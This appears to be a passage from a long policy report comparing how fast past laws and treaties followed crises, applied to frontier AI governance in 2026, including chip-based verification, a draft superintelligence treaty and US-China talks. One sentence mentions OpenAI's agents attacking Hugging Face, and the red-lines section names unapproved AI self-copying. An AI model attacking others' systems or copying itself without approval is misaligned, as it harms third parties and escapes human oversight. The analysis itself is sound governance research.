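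Scientists lobbied hard against the penalties, and members of Congress disagreed about whether federal rules should override those of cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, where local officials had begun to regulate university laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted a national commission like the one for atomic energy, postponed his bill in September 1977. It later died in a House committee, partly because the chairs of the committee and of the subcommittee working on it disliked each other (Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015)).

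New evidence also made a law seem less urgent. At a workshop in June 1977, specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that many people had come to see the early estimates of risk as exaggerated. A strict law in 1977 might have protected the public from a mostly imaginary danger, and Congress would then have had to repeal it.

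In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson says the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. Molecular biologists had written them without enough help from experts on infection, and the guidelines included no procedure for changing them. Fredrickson had also issued them before finishing the environmental study that federal law required, because the study could have taken years and the scientists' voluntary agreement was already weakening. Opponents sued. Revised guidelines took effect only in January 1979, so the rules stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years, although the NIH had chosen them for their flexibility.

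The biologists' voluntary pause is the most encouraging precedent for people who want AI companies to slow down voluntarily while governments prepare, but it may not apply well to those companies. The biologists were a small group who worked mostly at universities and depended on the same funder, and the experiments they put off were worth little money in 1974. Frontier AI companies do not depend on government grants. An agency could refuse to buy their products, but that would hurt them much less than losing a grant hurt a biologist. The NIH had no direct power over private laboratories and had to rely on other regulators to extend its rules to them.

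### What the fast cases share

All five fast laws followed what political scientists call a focusing event, a shock that the public could see and legislators could not easily ignore. Most of the slower laws lacked one. IVF produced a healthy baby. Early aeroplanes crashed often, but they killed few people at a time, many of them pilots who had accepted the risk.

Somebody had usually written a draft beforehand as well. The Interim Committee and Kefauver both had one. The Justice Department had sought many of the Patriot Act's powers before the attacks. European health officials agreed technical guidelines on vaccination certificates in January 2021, two months before the Commission proposed its regulation.

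Most of the fast laws did not have to wait for a new regulator either. The FDA already reviewed drugs, and the FBI already tapped telephones. The Atomic Energy Commission was new, but it inherited a working organisation. Sarbanes–Oxley created a body to oversee auditors, but the existing Securities and Exchange Commission supervised it. By contrast, Britain had only a voluntary body to license embryo research before the 1990 Act created one with legal powers. Existing regulators do not guarantee speed, though. Every EU country had a data protection authority long before the GDPR, which still took more than six years from proposal to application.

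Governments also act faster when a law binds few organisations. The atomic law bound mainly the government, while the GDPR covers almost any organisation that keeps personal data. Sarbanes–Oxley is an exception because it covered thousands of companies, though the duties that required the most work from them took the longest to apply.

By this measure, frontier AI looks more like atomic energy than personal data, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But those companies are private and rich, and there is not yet an AI agency comparable to the FDA in 1962. The federal body that tests AI models is small and has no statutory basis.

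A divided government can still pass laws quickly. When Congress passed the Patriot Act and Sarbanes–Oxley, Democrats controlled the Senate while Republicans held the House and the White House. This matters for the two years from January 2027, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who has often opposed binding rules on AI. In 2002 Bush had also preferred a bill milder than Sarbanes–Oxley, but he signed the stricter one once opposition to it had disappeared.

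Dodd–Frank shows that these conditions are not enough for fast legislation. The financial crisis was a very large shock, several agencies already supervised banks, and the Treasury published a detailed plan in June 2009. Congress still took 22 months from Lehman's collapse to pass the law, and regulators then had to write hundreds of rules. Yet Congress had created a $700 billion rescue fund for the banks within 18 days of the collapse. Congress can act much faster when an industry wants its help than when the industry has money and reasons to resist. An AI disaster would probably bring requests both for laws that help the industry and for laws that it would resist.

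Wilkinson and colleagues studied three crises for Chatham House and arrived at a similar list. They conclude that the response to the financial crisis worked because four conditions held at once. The crisis harmed all the major economies. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. People understood how a banking panic spreads. A few officials had enough authority to act without waiting for everyone's agreement.

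Their second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. It disrupted hospitals across England and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre dealt with it informally, and the government later centralised its response to cyberattacks. WannaCry changed very little internationally, because no organisation had the power to act.

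COVID-19 did far more damage than either, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths, but Chatham House treats it as a failure of governance. Countries argued over where the virus came from, politicians attacked the experts, and governments competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization could not force anyone to follow its advice. The pandemic led to few lasting international arrangements for dealing with the next one.

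The record of the pandemic is different for national and EU law. The EU passed its COVID certificate within three months of the Commission's proposal, because member states that disagreed about much else all wanted their citizens to be able to travel. Whether a crisis harms states equally matters most for agreements between them, which need every major power to want the same thing. Congress could pass the drug amendments whatever happened in other countries.

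Understanding the cause seems important in both settings. Doctors could connect thalidomide to a recognisable pattern of deformities, and anyone could understand that a company had lied about its profits. An accident with AI may be harder to explain. The newsletter The Option Space asks whether governments would coordinate after an AI system shut down electricity grids in several countries for a week. The chances of coordination would be fairly good by Chatham House's conditions, because the harm would be shared and grid regulators already exist. But the chances could fall if the AI company blamed a customer, the customer blamed a hacker and investigators needed a year to find out who was right.

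### Whether fast laws were good, and whether they lasted

Laws passed quickly have sometimes done little. The steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in April 1838, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law about ten weeks later. The law required "suitable" lifeboats without defining the word, and had local judges appoint inspectors, who each decided what was safe. Boats kept exploding, and in 1852, 33 days after another disaster, Congress passed a much better law with pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Congress acted even faster the second time, but legislators had spent 14 years learning what the first law lacked. Enforcement remained local and patchy. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, blew up and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress set up a central inspection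 service in 1871.

This 33-year history suggests that legislators learn much of what they need to know only after a law takes effect, though a single case cannot show that first laws always fail. Legislators might not get several attempts at regulating AI.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* worked better, but parts of it soon caused problems. Congress had expected to make changes, and wrote into the Act that any legislation would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". The secrecy rules offended Britain, which built its own bomb by 1952. The government's monopoly also kept companies from building nuclear power stations, so Congress rewrote the law in 1954. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Atomic Energy Acts*, companies could then build and run reactors if they obtained licences. The new law kept civilian control of atomic energy, which the scientists had fought hardest for.

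The drug amendments have lasted longest in something like their original form, and companies still have to prove that their drugs work. At the amendments' fiftieth anniversary, according to RAPS, the FDA's commissioner quoted a predecessor who had ranked the day Kennedy signed them behind only 1906 and 1938 in the agency's history, though an agency can be expected to praise a law that gave it power. The requirement to prove effectiveness also let the FDA review drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and it found about a thousand products ineffective. The law applied to new drugs at once, but the review of older ones began in 1966 and took until the 1980s.

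The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, and that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962. If Peltzman was even partly right, a law can last sixty years and still do considerable harm that nobody notices, because patients rarely know about medicines that companies never developed.

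Officials used one section of the Patriot Act to collect records of millions of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised it. Congress ended the bulk collection the next month. Congress had set the section and 15 others to expire at the end of 2005, which should have forced a careful review, but in 2006 it made 14 of the 16 permanent. The telephone records section, one of the other two, lapsed in 2020. An expiry date is therefore weaker protection than it seems, although it worked for the EU's COVID certificate, which ended in June 2023 after one extension.

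Congress can also act fast without much debate. In December 2015, eight months after Chinese researchers reported editing the genes of human embryos, it attached a clause to a spending bill that stopped the FDA from considering any treatment that would change inherited genes. Spivak and colleagues criticize the clause for cutting short a national discussion that scientists and the public had only just begun. The clause also hindered treatments meant to keep mothers from passing on certain rare diseases. Congress renewed it the following year.

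Sarbanes–Oxley had mixed results. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected its rules on internal controls to cost an average company $91,000 a year, but many large companies spent millions in the first year. In 2010 Congress exempted smaller companies from audits of these controls but kept the law's main provisions.

Laws that took longer to pass have not clearly done better. Dodd–Frank took almost two years to pass, and by 2018 Congress had loosened the law's supervision of medium-sized banks. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser supervision in its review.

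The best argument for delay is Britain's experience with embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned research on human embryos, but the bill ran out of time. Over the next five years scientists explained what the research was for, while a voluntary body set up by doctors and research funders inspected the clinics. In 1990 Parliament allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old under licence, and that limit has lasted for more than three decades. A law passed in 1985 would probably have been worse. But the delay did little harm because the voluntary body worked and the research threatened nobody outside the laboratory. Someone who expects dangerous AI by 2028 cannot assume that waiting would be as safe.

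### What the record leaves out

Crises that led to no new law are harder to remember and collect than those that led to fast laws, and they may be much more common. In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at an American elementary school. In April 2013, 54 senators voted to extend background checks on gun buyers, six fewer than the bill needed. In 2018 the public learned that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the Facebook data of up to 87 million people. Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive on television, but five years later it had still passed no general privacy law.

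So the fast cases show how quickly a legislature can act, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is to act. An observer in the spring of 1977 would reasonably have predicted a federal law on recombinant DNA, but none passed. Chatham House warns that the opportunity a crisis creates soon passes as attention moves elsewhere and interest groups recover. Wilkinson and colleagues also drew Chatham House's four conditions from only three crises, and they already knew how each had turned out.

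A law passed only after a disaster comes too late to prevent that disaster. This was tolerable with thalidomide, because doctors could stop prescribing it and unused tablets were harmless. It would be much less tolerable with a dangerous AI model whose weights were already public. The most useful AI accident for governments would be bad enough to frighten legislators but limited enough to leave them time to act, and nobody can ensure that the first accident will be of that kind.

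None of these technologies changed as quickly as AI, either. Thalidomide did not change at all between Kefauver first telling the press about it and Kennedy signing the amendments. Recombinant DNA is the nearest comparison. The guidelines were out of date within six months, but the revision did not take effect until 30 months after the NIH first issued them. If the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows about 180-fold in 30 months. An agency that revised its AI rules at the NIH's pace would be applying the old rules to systems far more capable than any that existed when the rules were written.

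## How fast rival states have reached agreements

A government can pass a law without asking its rivals, but rivals can only reach an agreement if they want the same text at the same time. Each also wants a way to verify that the others comply. Agreements between rivals have therefore tended to take longer than the fastest national laws.

The times in the table run from the first formal negotiating session or, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the first full draft. Years of speeches and proposals came before most of these starting points.

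| Agreement | Talks begin | Signature or adoption | Entry into force | Months to sign | Further months to enter into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, on international control of atomic energy | June 1946 | Never | Never | – | – |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 57 | 2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 34 | 20 |
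| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 72 | 6 |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 2 | 1 |
| Convention on assistance after nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | February 1987 | 2 | 5 |
| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 | 15 |

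Only the two conventions on nuclear accidents entered into force within two years of the first talks. Governments adopted them five months after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. One obliges a country to warn others when radioactivity from an accident could cross a border, and the other sets out how countries request and provide help, but neither made any reactor safer. The Montreal Protocol took about two years and one month to enter into force, and its first limit on production began six months later. The three nuclear arms treaties took between four and a half and six and a half years.

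Drafting did not take up most of that time. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Test Ban Treaty in ten days in Moscow in July 1963. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks and stayed away for 16 months, and the breakthrough came only in February 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal also cover American missile defences. The ten days in Moscow followed almost five years of failure, which makes them a weaker precedent for an AI treaty by 2028.

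### The plan that failed

Ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to a UN commission. An international authority would control the world's uranium and own or run every dangerous atomic plant. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, and no country could veto punishment for violations. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs before the controls were in place. The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

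*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them discuss this failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame growing hostility between the two countries, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and political manoeuvring in Washington. Stalin was already building a bomb, so a fairer plan might have failed too.

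Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that locks in somebody else's lead. Amodei's proposals have this problem because they would also keep China behind.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) locked in an advantage for five countries by letting them keep nuclear weapons and forbidding them to every other member, and most of the world still signed it. Boudreaux and colleagues think it became possible because by then the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both gained if nobody else got the bomb. Most of the countries that gave something up had not written the first drafts. An AI agreement on this pattern would have the United States and China cooperate to keep dangerous models away from criminals and smaller states. Chinese companies would probably have to stop publishing the weights of their best models, which has been one of their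 main ways of competing with American companies.

### Why the quick agreements were quick

Negotiators often finished quickly by leaving out whatever they could not settle. For years the United States and the Soviet Union had tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In July they dropped underground tests from the proposed ban. Each country could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water from outside the other's territory, for instance by collecting fallout with aircraft, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

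The negotiators also had a draft to work from. The United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban in August 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and made both leaders more interested in an agreement.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but it did not slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more underground tests after the treaty than they had tests of any kind before it. France and China refused to sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. A quick AI agreement could leave a similar gap. States could easily check a ban on releasing certain models to the public, because anyone can see what a company has released, but companies could still train those models and use them internally, including for automated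 research.

Chernobyl produced two conventions quickly for much the same reasons. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the accident for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radioactivity. Experts from many countries met in Vienna on 21 July and had drafted both conventions by 15 August. They started from non-binding guidelines on the same two subjects, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. The conventions let each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and they do not cover how countries should design and run their reactors. Governments adopted a convention on that in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

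The Montreal Protocol limited what companies could make. Governments had adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, which committed them to research and cooperation and gave them a framework to add limits to. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The protocol covered only eight chemicals, which few companies produced. Each country reported its own figures, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

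Frontier AI also has few producers. But several chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for the products they gave up, whereas an AI company has no such substitute for a more capable model. The closest option would be to sell more services based on its existing models.

The INF Treaty shows what states can achieve when they take longer and accept inspectors. It banned a whole class of missiles, and by mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one of the technical problems with verification. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing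 Russia of breaking it.

### What carries over to AI

Critics of the nuclear analogy say AI is too different from a bomb for the comparison to help. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, give three reasons why AI is harder to control. Private companies lead its development, it is digital rather than physical, and it may have changed by the time negotiators finish. Test Ban negotiators argued for five years, but nuclear explosions didn't change in kind during that time. A definition of dangerous AI that was sound when talks began might cover the wrong systems by the time states signed.

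Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies differ, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, great powers seriously considered ideas between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have seemed naive, including handing the world's most powerful weapon to an international body. This supports Chatham House's advice to have drafts ready before a crisis, though it also shows that a well-prepared draft can fail during one.

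Another study in the review, by Jeffrey Ding, looks at American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. States can share a simple safety idea fairly easily. Sharing more complex technology takes much more trust, because the two sides' engineers have to work closely together and each side risks revealing secrets. If the same is true of AI, the United States and China could soon exchange a list of dangers worth testing for, but would hesitate to share the tests themselves or how they secure their models.

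Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for limits on military AI. They suggest confidence-building measures instead, in which states share more about what they are doing without giving anything up. Even in the nuclear field, rivals are agreeing to less than they used to. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

States can reach agreements faster by leaving their rivals out. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched a proposal for a compact on extreme AI risks. The proposal draws on the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control as precedents, according to *The essential convergence* (2026), a notice from GCSP, the Geneva research centre that hosted the launch. Governments signed the landmine ban in December 1997, 14 months after Canada challenged them to agree on one, but the United States, Russia and China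 have never joined. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the companies it was meant to restrain.

### What an AI agreement would have to verify

Most serious proposals would limit the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips, which inspectors can find and count, that an agreement could focus on them. The parties would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Some of this monitoring is possible now, but some would depend on technology that does not yet exist in a form a rival would trust.

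| What a party wants to know | What it could use now | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales records, spies | Finding small sites and smuggled chips |
| Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Inspectors with access to the building, the operator's records | Tamper-resistant checks built into the chips |
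| How large a training run is | The same, with much cooperation from the operator | Confirming the records without revealing the model |
| Whether researchers are finding better training methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Any method that reliably finds secret research |
| Whether a finished model is dangerous | Tests that the developer or an outsider runs | Tests that experts on both sides accept as conclusive |

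Inspectors can already tell a lot from outside a data centre, because large numbers of chips use so much electricity. Finding out what the chips compute is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. An inspector could later repeat a short stretch of the training and check that it leads from one record to the next, which would make it hard for a company to hide a large run or lie about it. The inspector would need some of the company's data and code, which might show a rival government how to build a better model.

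Engineers could reduce that problem by building the checks into the chips, so that each chip reported only whether it had been used within the rules. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the chips or designed them to give false reports. It would probably take years to develop such chips and many more to replace the ones already in use.

An agreement not to build "unsafe" AI would be much harder to verify than an agreement on how many chips may work together, because nobody can yet examine a model and prove to a sceptical rival how it will behave. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the neutron detector, by contrast, measured something physical, which trained experts could check against an objective standard.

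### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a full draft. The agreement would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers could make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. People could go on using existing models.

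The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations and would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. The Utah bill that the White House opposed would have covered only models above 10^26, a hundred times the draft's upper limit. That limit is low even by the standards of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow.

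To enforce the limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and put inspectors where the chips are used. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored building.

A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. Suppose each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second. Someone secretly running 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22. A group with 16 chips could therefore train a model without the legally required approval before any inspector knew about it. A hundred such groups working together over the internet could in principle reach the upper limit in about a week too, though slow connections would make it take much longer.

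Limits on computing power do not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with less. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained at the limit after three years would be as capable as one that needed eight times the limit at the start. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban is probably the draft's weakest part, because a few researchers with a good idea are much harder to find than a data centre.

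The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and would try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries paused together but did nothing about anyone else, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. States that refused to join could face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues admit that the draft would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. The draft would stop every country at the same limit, which largely avoids the Soviet complaint about the Baruch Plan but makes it unattractive to the United States. China would probably also object, because inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips and might learn confidential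 details of Chinese models.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist either. They offer the draft as a goal, with a plan for reaching it in stages, so that it is ready if governments change their minds. They also warn that delay could make the agreement impossible to verify, as chips spread and companies find ways to train models with fewer of them.

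### When would the limits end?

A country deciding whether to sign an AI agreement would want to know how long the limits would last. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks for guidance in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including the NPT, the Montreal Protocol and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. None of those he examined specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the treaty would end. They deal mainly with what happens when one member wants to leave before that point.

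Finke considers several ways of ending an AI agreement and prefers conditions that track the actual risk, leave states enough freedom and are easy to check, but these aims conflict. A fixed term, such as five years, is easy to check, but AI may be no safer when it ends, and companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough to continue, though governments might dislike letting outsiders decide and might weigh the risks differently. The council could instead wait for answers to specific technical problems, such as a mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things, but solving these might not remove every danger.

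He recommends combining some of these. The limits would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, set up at the start, would work out the conditions under which development could safely continue. This would let a government with only two years sign before anyone had settled what counts as safe. But the parties would be putting off what may be their hardest argument, and any that disliked the organisation's answer could still leave.

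Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, a period based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one. About a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of 1936, which gave the other navies time to plan for the end of the limits. With frontier AI, most predictions of what the technology will look like would be out of date before a two-year notice period ended.

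### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far discussed much smaller steps than a treaty. Their officials first met formally on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation had no provision for verification, but neither side gave up anything it wanted, since no government is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war on its own.

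Donald Trump took office two months later, and the talks resumed only in 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold a new round. Former American officials told him that Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the talks, which is a reason to hold them even if neither side intends to limit anything.

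Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the September round of AI talks, held as part of trade talks the weekend before Xi visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident or what either side would have to report.

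The White House also set a limit on the talks. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

A warning channel resembles both the Chernobyl conventions, which are the fastest agreements in the table, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The superpowers agreed on the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working by the end of August. The AI channel seems to be taking longer to set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Bessent still spoke of establishing it on 10 November, more than six weeks after the announcement. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

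AI incidents are harder to report over a hotline than a missile launch or a cloud of radioactive dust, because the government may not know about them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that the US and China would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which of them to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

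A channel between governments also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks the AI channel could survive a period of tension if it protects sensitive information well enough. But Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

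Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI, but he described the agreement in two different ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover even a single drone's choice of target. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under that second version, a commander could approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines.

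The difference would matter a great deal in a war, but nobody outside the talks can tell which version the leaders meant, because no written statement included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Xinhua quotes Xi only as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The leaders could have written down more, since on the same day they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)).

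The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement but is weaker in form. It would also be very hard to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could switch between the two with a software update. Both armed forces have a reason to do so in wartime, when waiting for approval would slow them down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He supports clear limits, but says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. Developing such scenarios together could be a useful task for the dialogue, since neither side would have to reveal an AI model.

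The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is not clear whether the round took place that day or produced anything. The September round had produced only plans for a channel and another meeting, and further American limits on chips in mid-November gave Beijing a new grievance. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expected China to answer further restrictions with its own.

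### The United Nations and the call for red lines

The United Nations includes both rivals, but it has moved slowly and avoided binding measures. In September 2024 its members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. In August 2025 the General Assembly gave the panel 40 members, who assess the evidence without recommending particular policies. It also scheduled the dialogue to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI, so they don't cover the military uses that Trump and Xi discussed.

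The panel warned in July 2026, 22 months after the original promise, that the window for governance might close. Setting up a source of advice had therefore taken most of two years. The panel may still prove useful, because the negotiators at Montreal relied on scientists whose findings most governments accepted, and states that disagree about whether AI is dangerous are unlikely to accept limits on it.

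Others wanted governments to move much faster. In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI to be in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Red lines are things that AI should never do or be used for. The organisers' examples included launching nuclear weapons, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and an AI system copying itself without human approval.

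That gave governments 15 months. Of the agreements in the table, only the Chernobyl conventions entered into force that quickly, and they had no real enforcement. In early December 2026, with less than a month left, no agreement on the red lines was in sight. The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to covering one of them, but it involves only two countries and has no published text.

The call still had some advantages. It sought to ban only a few extreme uses, and the quick agreements that succeeded were also narrow. A state gives up little by promising not to let AI launch nuclear weapons. Supporters could have accepted a bare declaration on that point and left enforcement for later, but it would have been much like the promise Biden and Xi had already made in Lima, and nobody could have checked whether states were keeping it.

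The next deadline is 2027, when Andy Burnham hopes the G20 will agree on his compact. China and the United States are both members, but Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

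## What the United States has done about AI since 2023

Most frontier AI companies are American, so the United States could regulate them without waiting for a treaty. Since 2023, presidents have acted on AI within weeks and a few states have passed laws within a year, but Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Most of the presidents' quick actions were voluntary for companies or did not last.

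| Measure | Who acted | First known draft or bill | Adopted | Months to adopt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on AI safety | President Biden | – | October 2023 | – | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Order on voluntary review before release | President Trump | May 2026 | June 2026 | About 1 | Voluntary |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Trump administration | – | June 2026 | – | Lifted the same month |
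| Accord on super intelligence | White House and six companies | – | September 2026 | – | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | California | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 | Applied since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 | Applies from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress | June 2026 | Not adopted | 6 so far | Lapses in January 2027 |
| Energy permitting bill | Congress | September 2026 | Passed in December 2026 | Under 3 | Awaiting Trump's signature |

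### Two presidents' orders

Joe Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used a 1950 law on defence production to make companies tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department took more than ten months, until September 2024, to propose the reporting rule that Winter and Bullock describe. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

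Trump issued an order of his own after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he backed away from a first version in May because of concerns about regulation and signed a milder one on 2 June. Under the order, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly rules out requiring a licence or permit to release a model.

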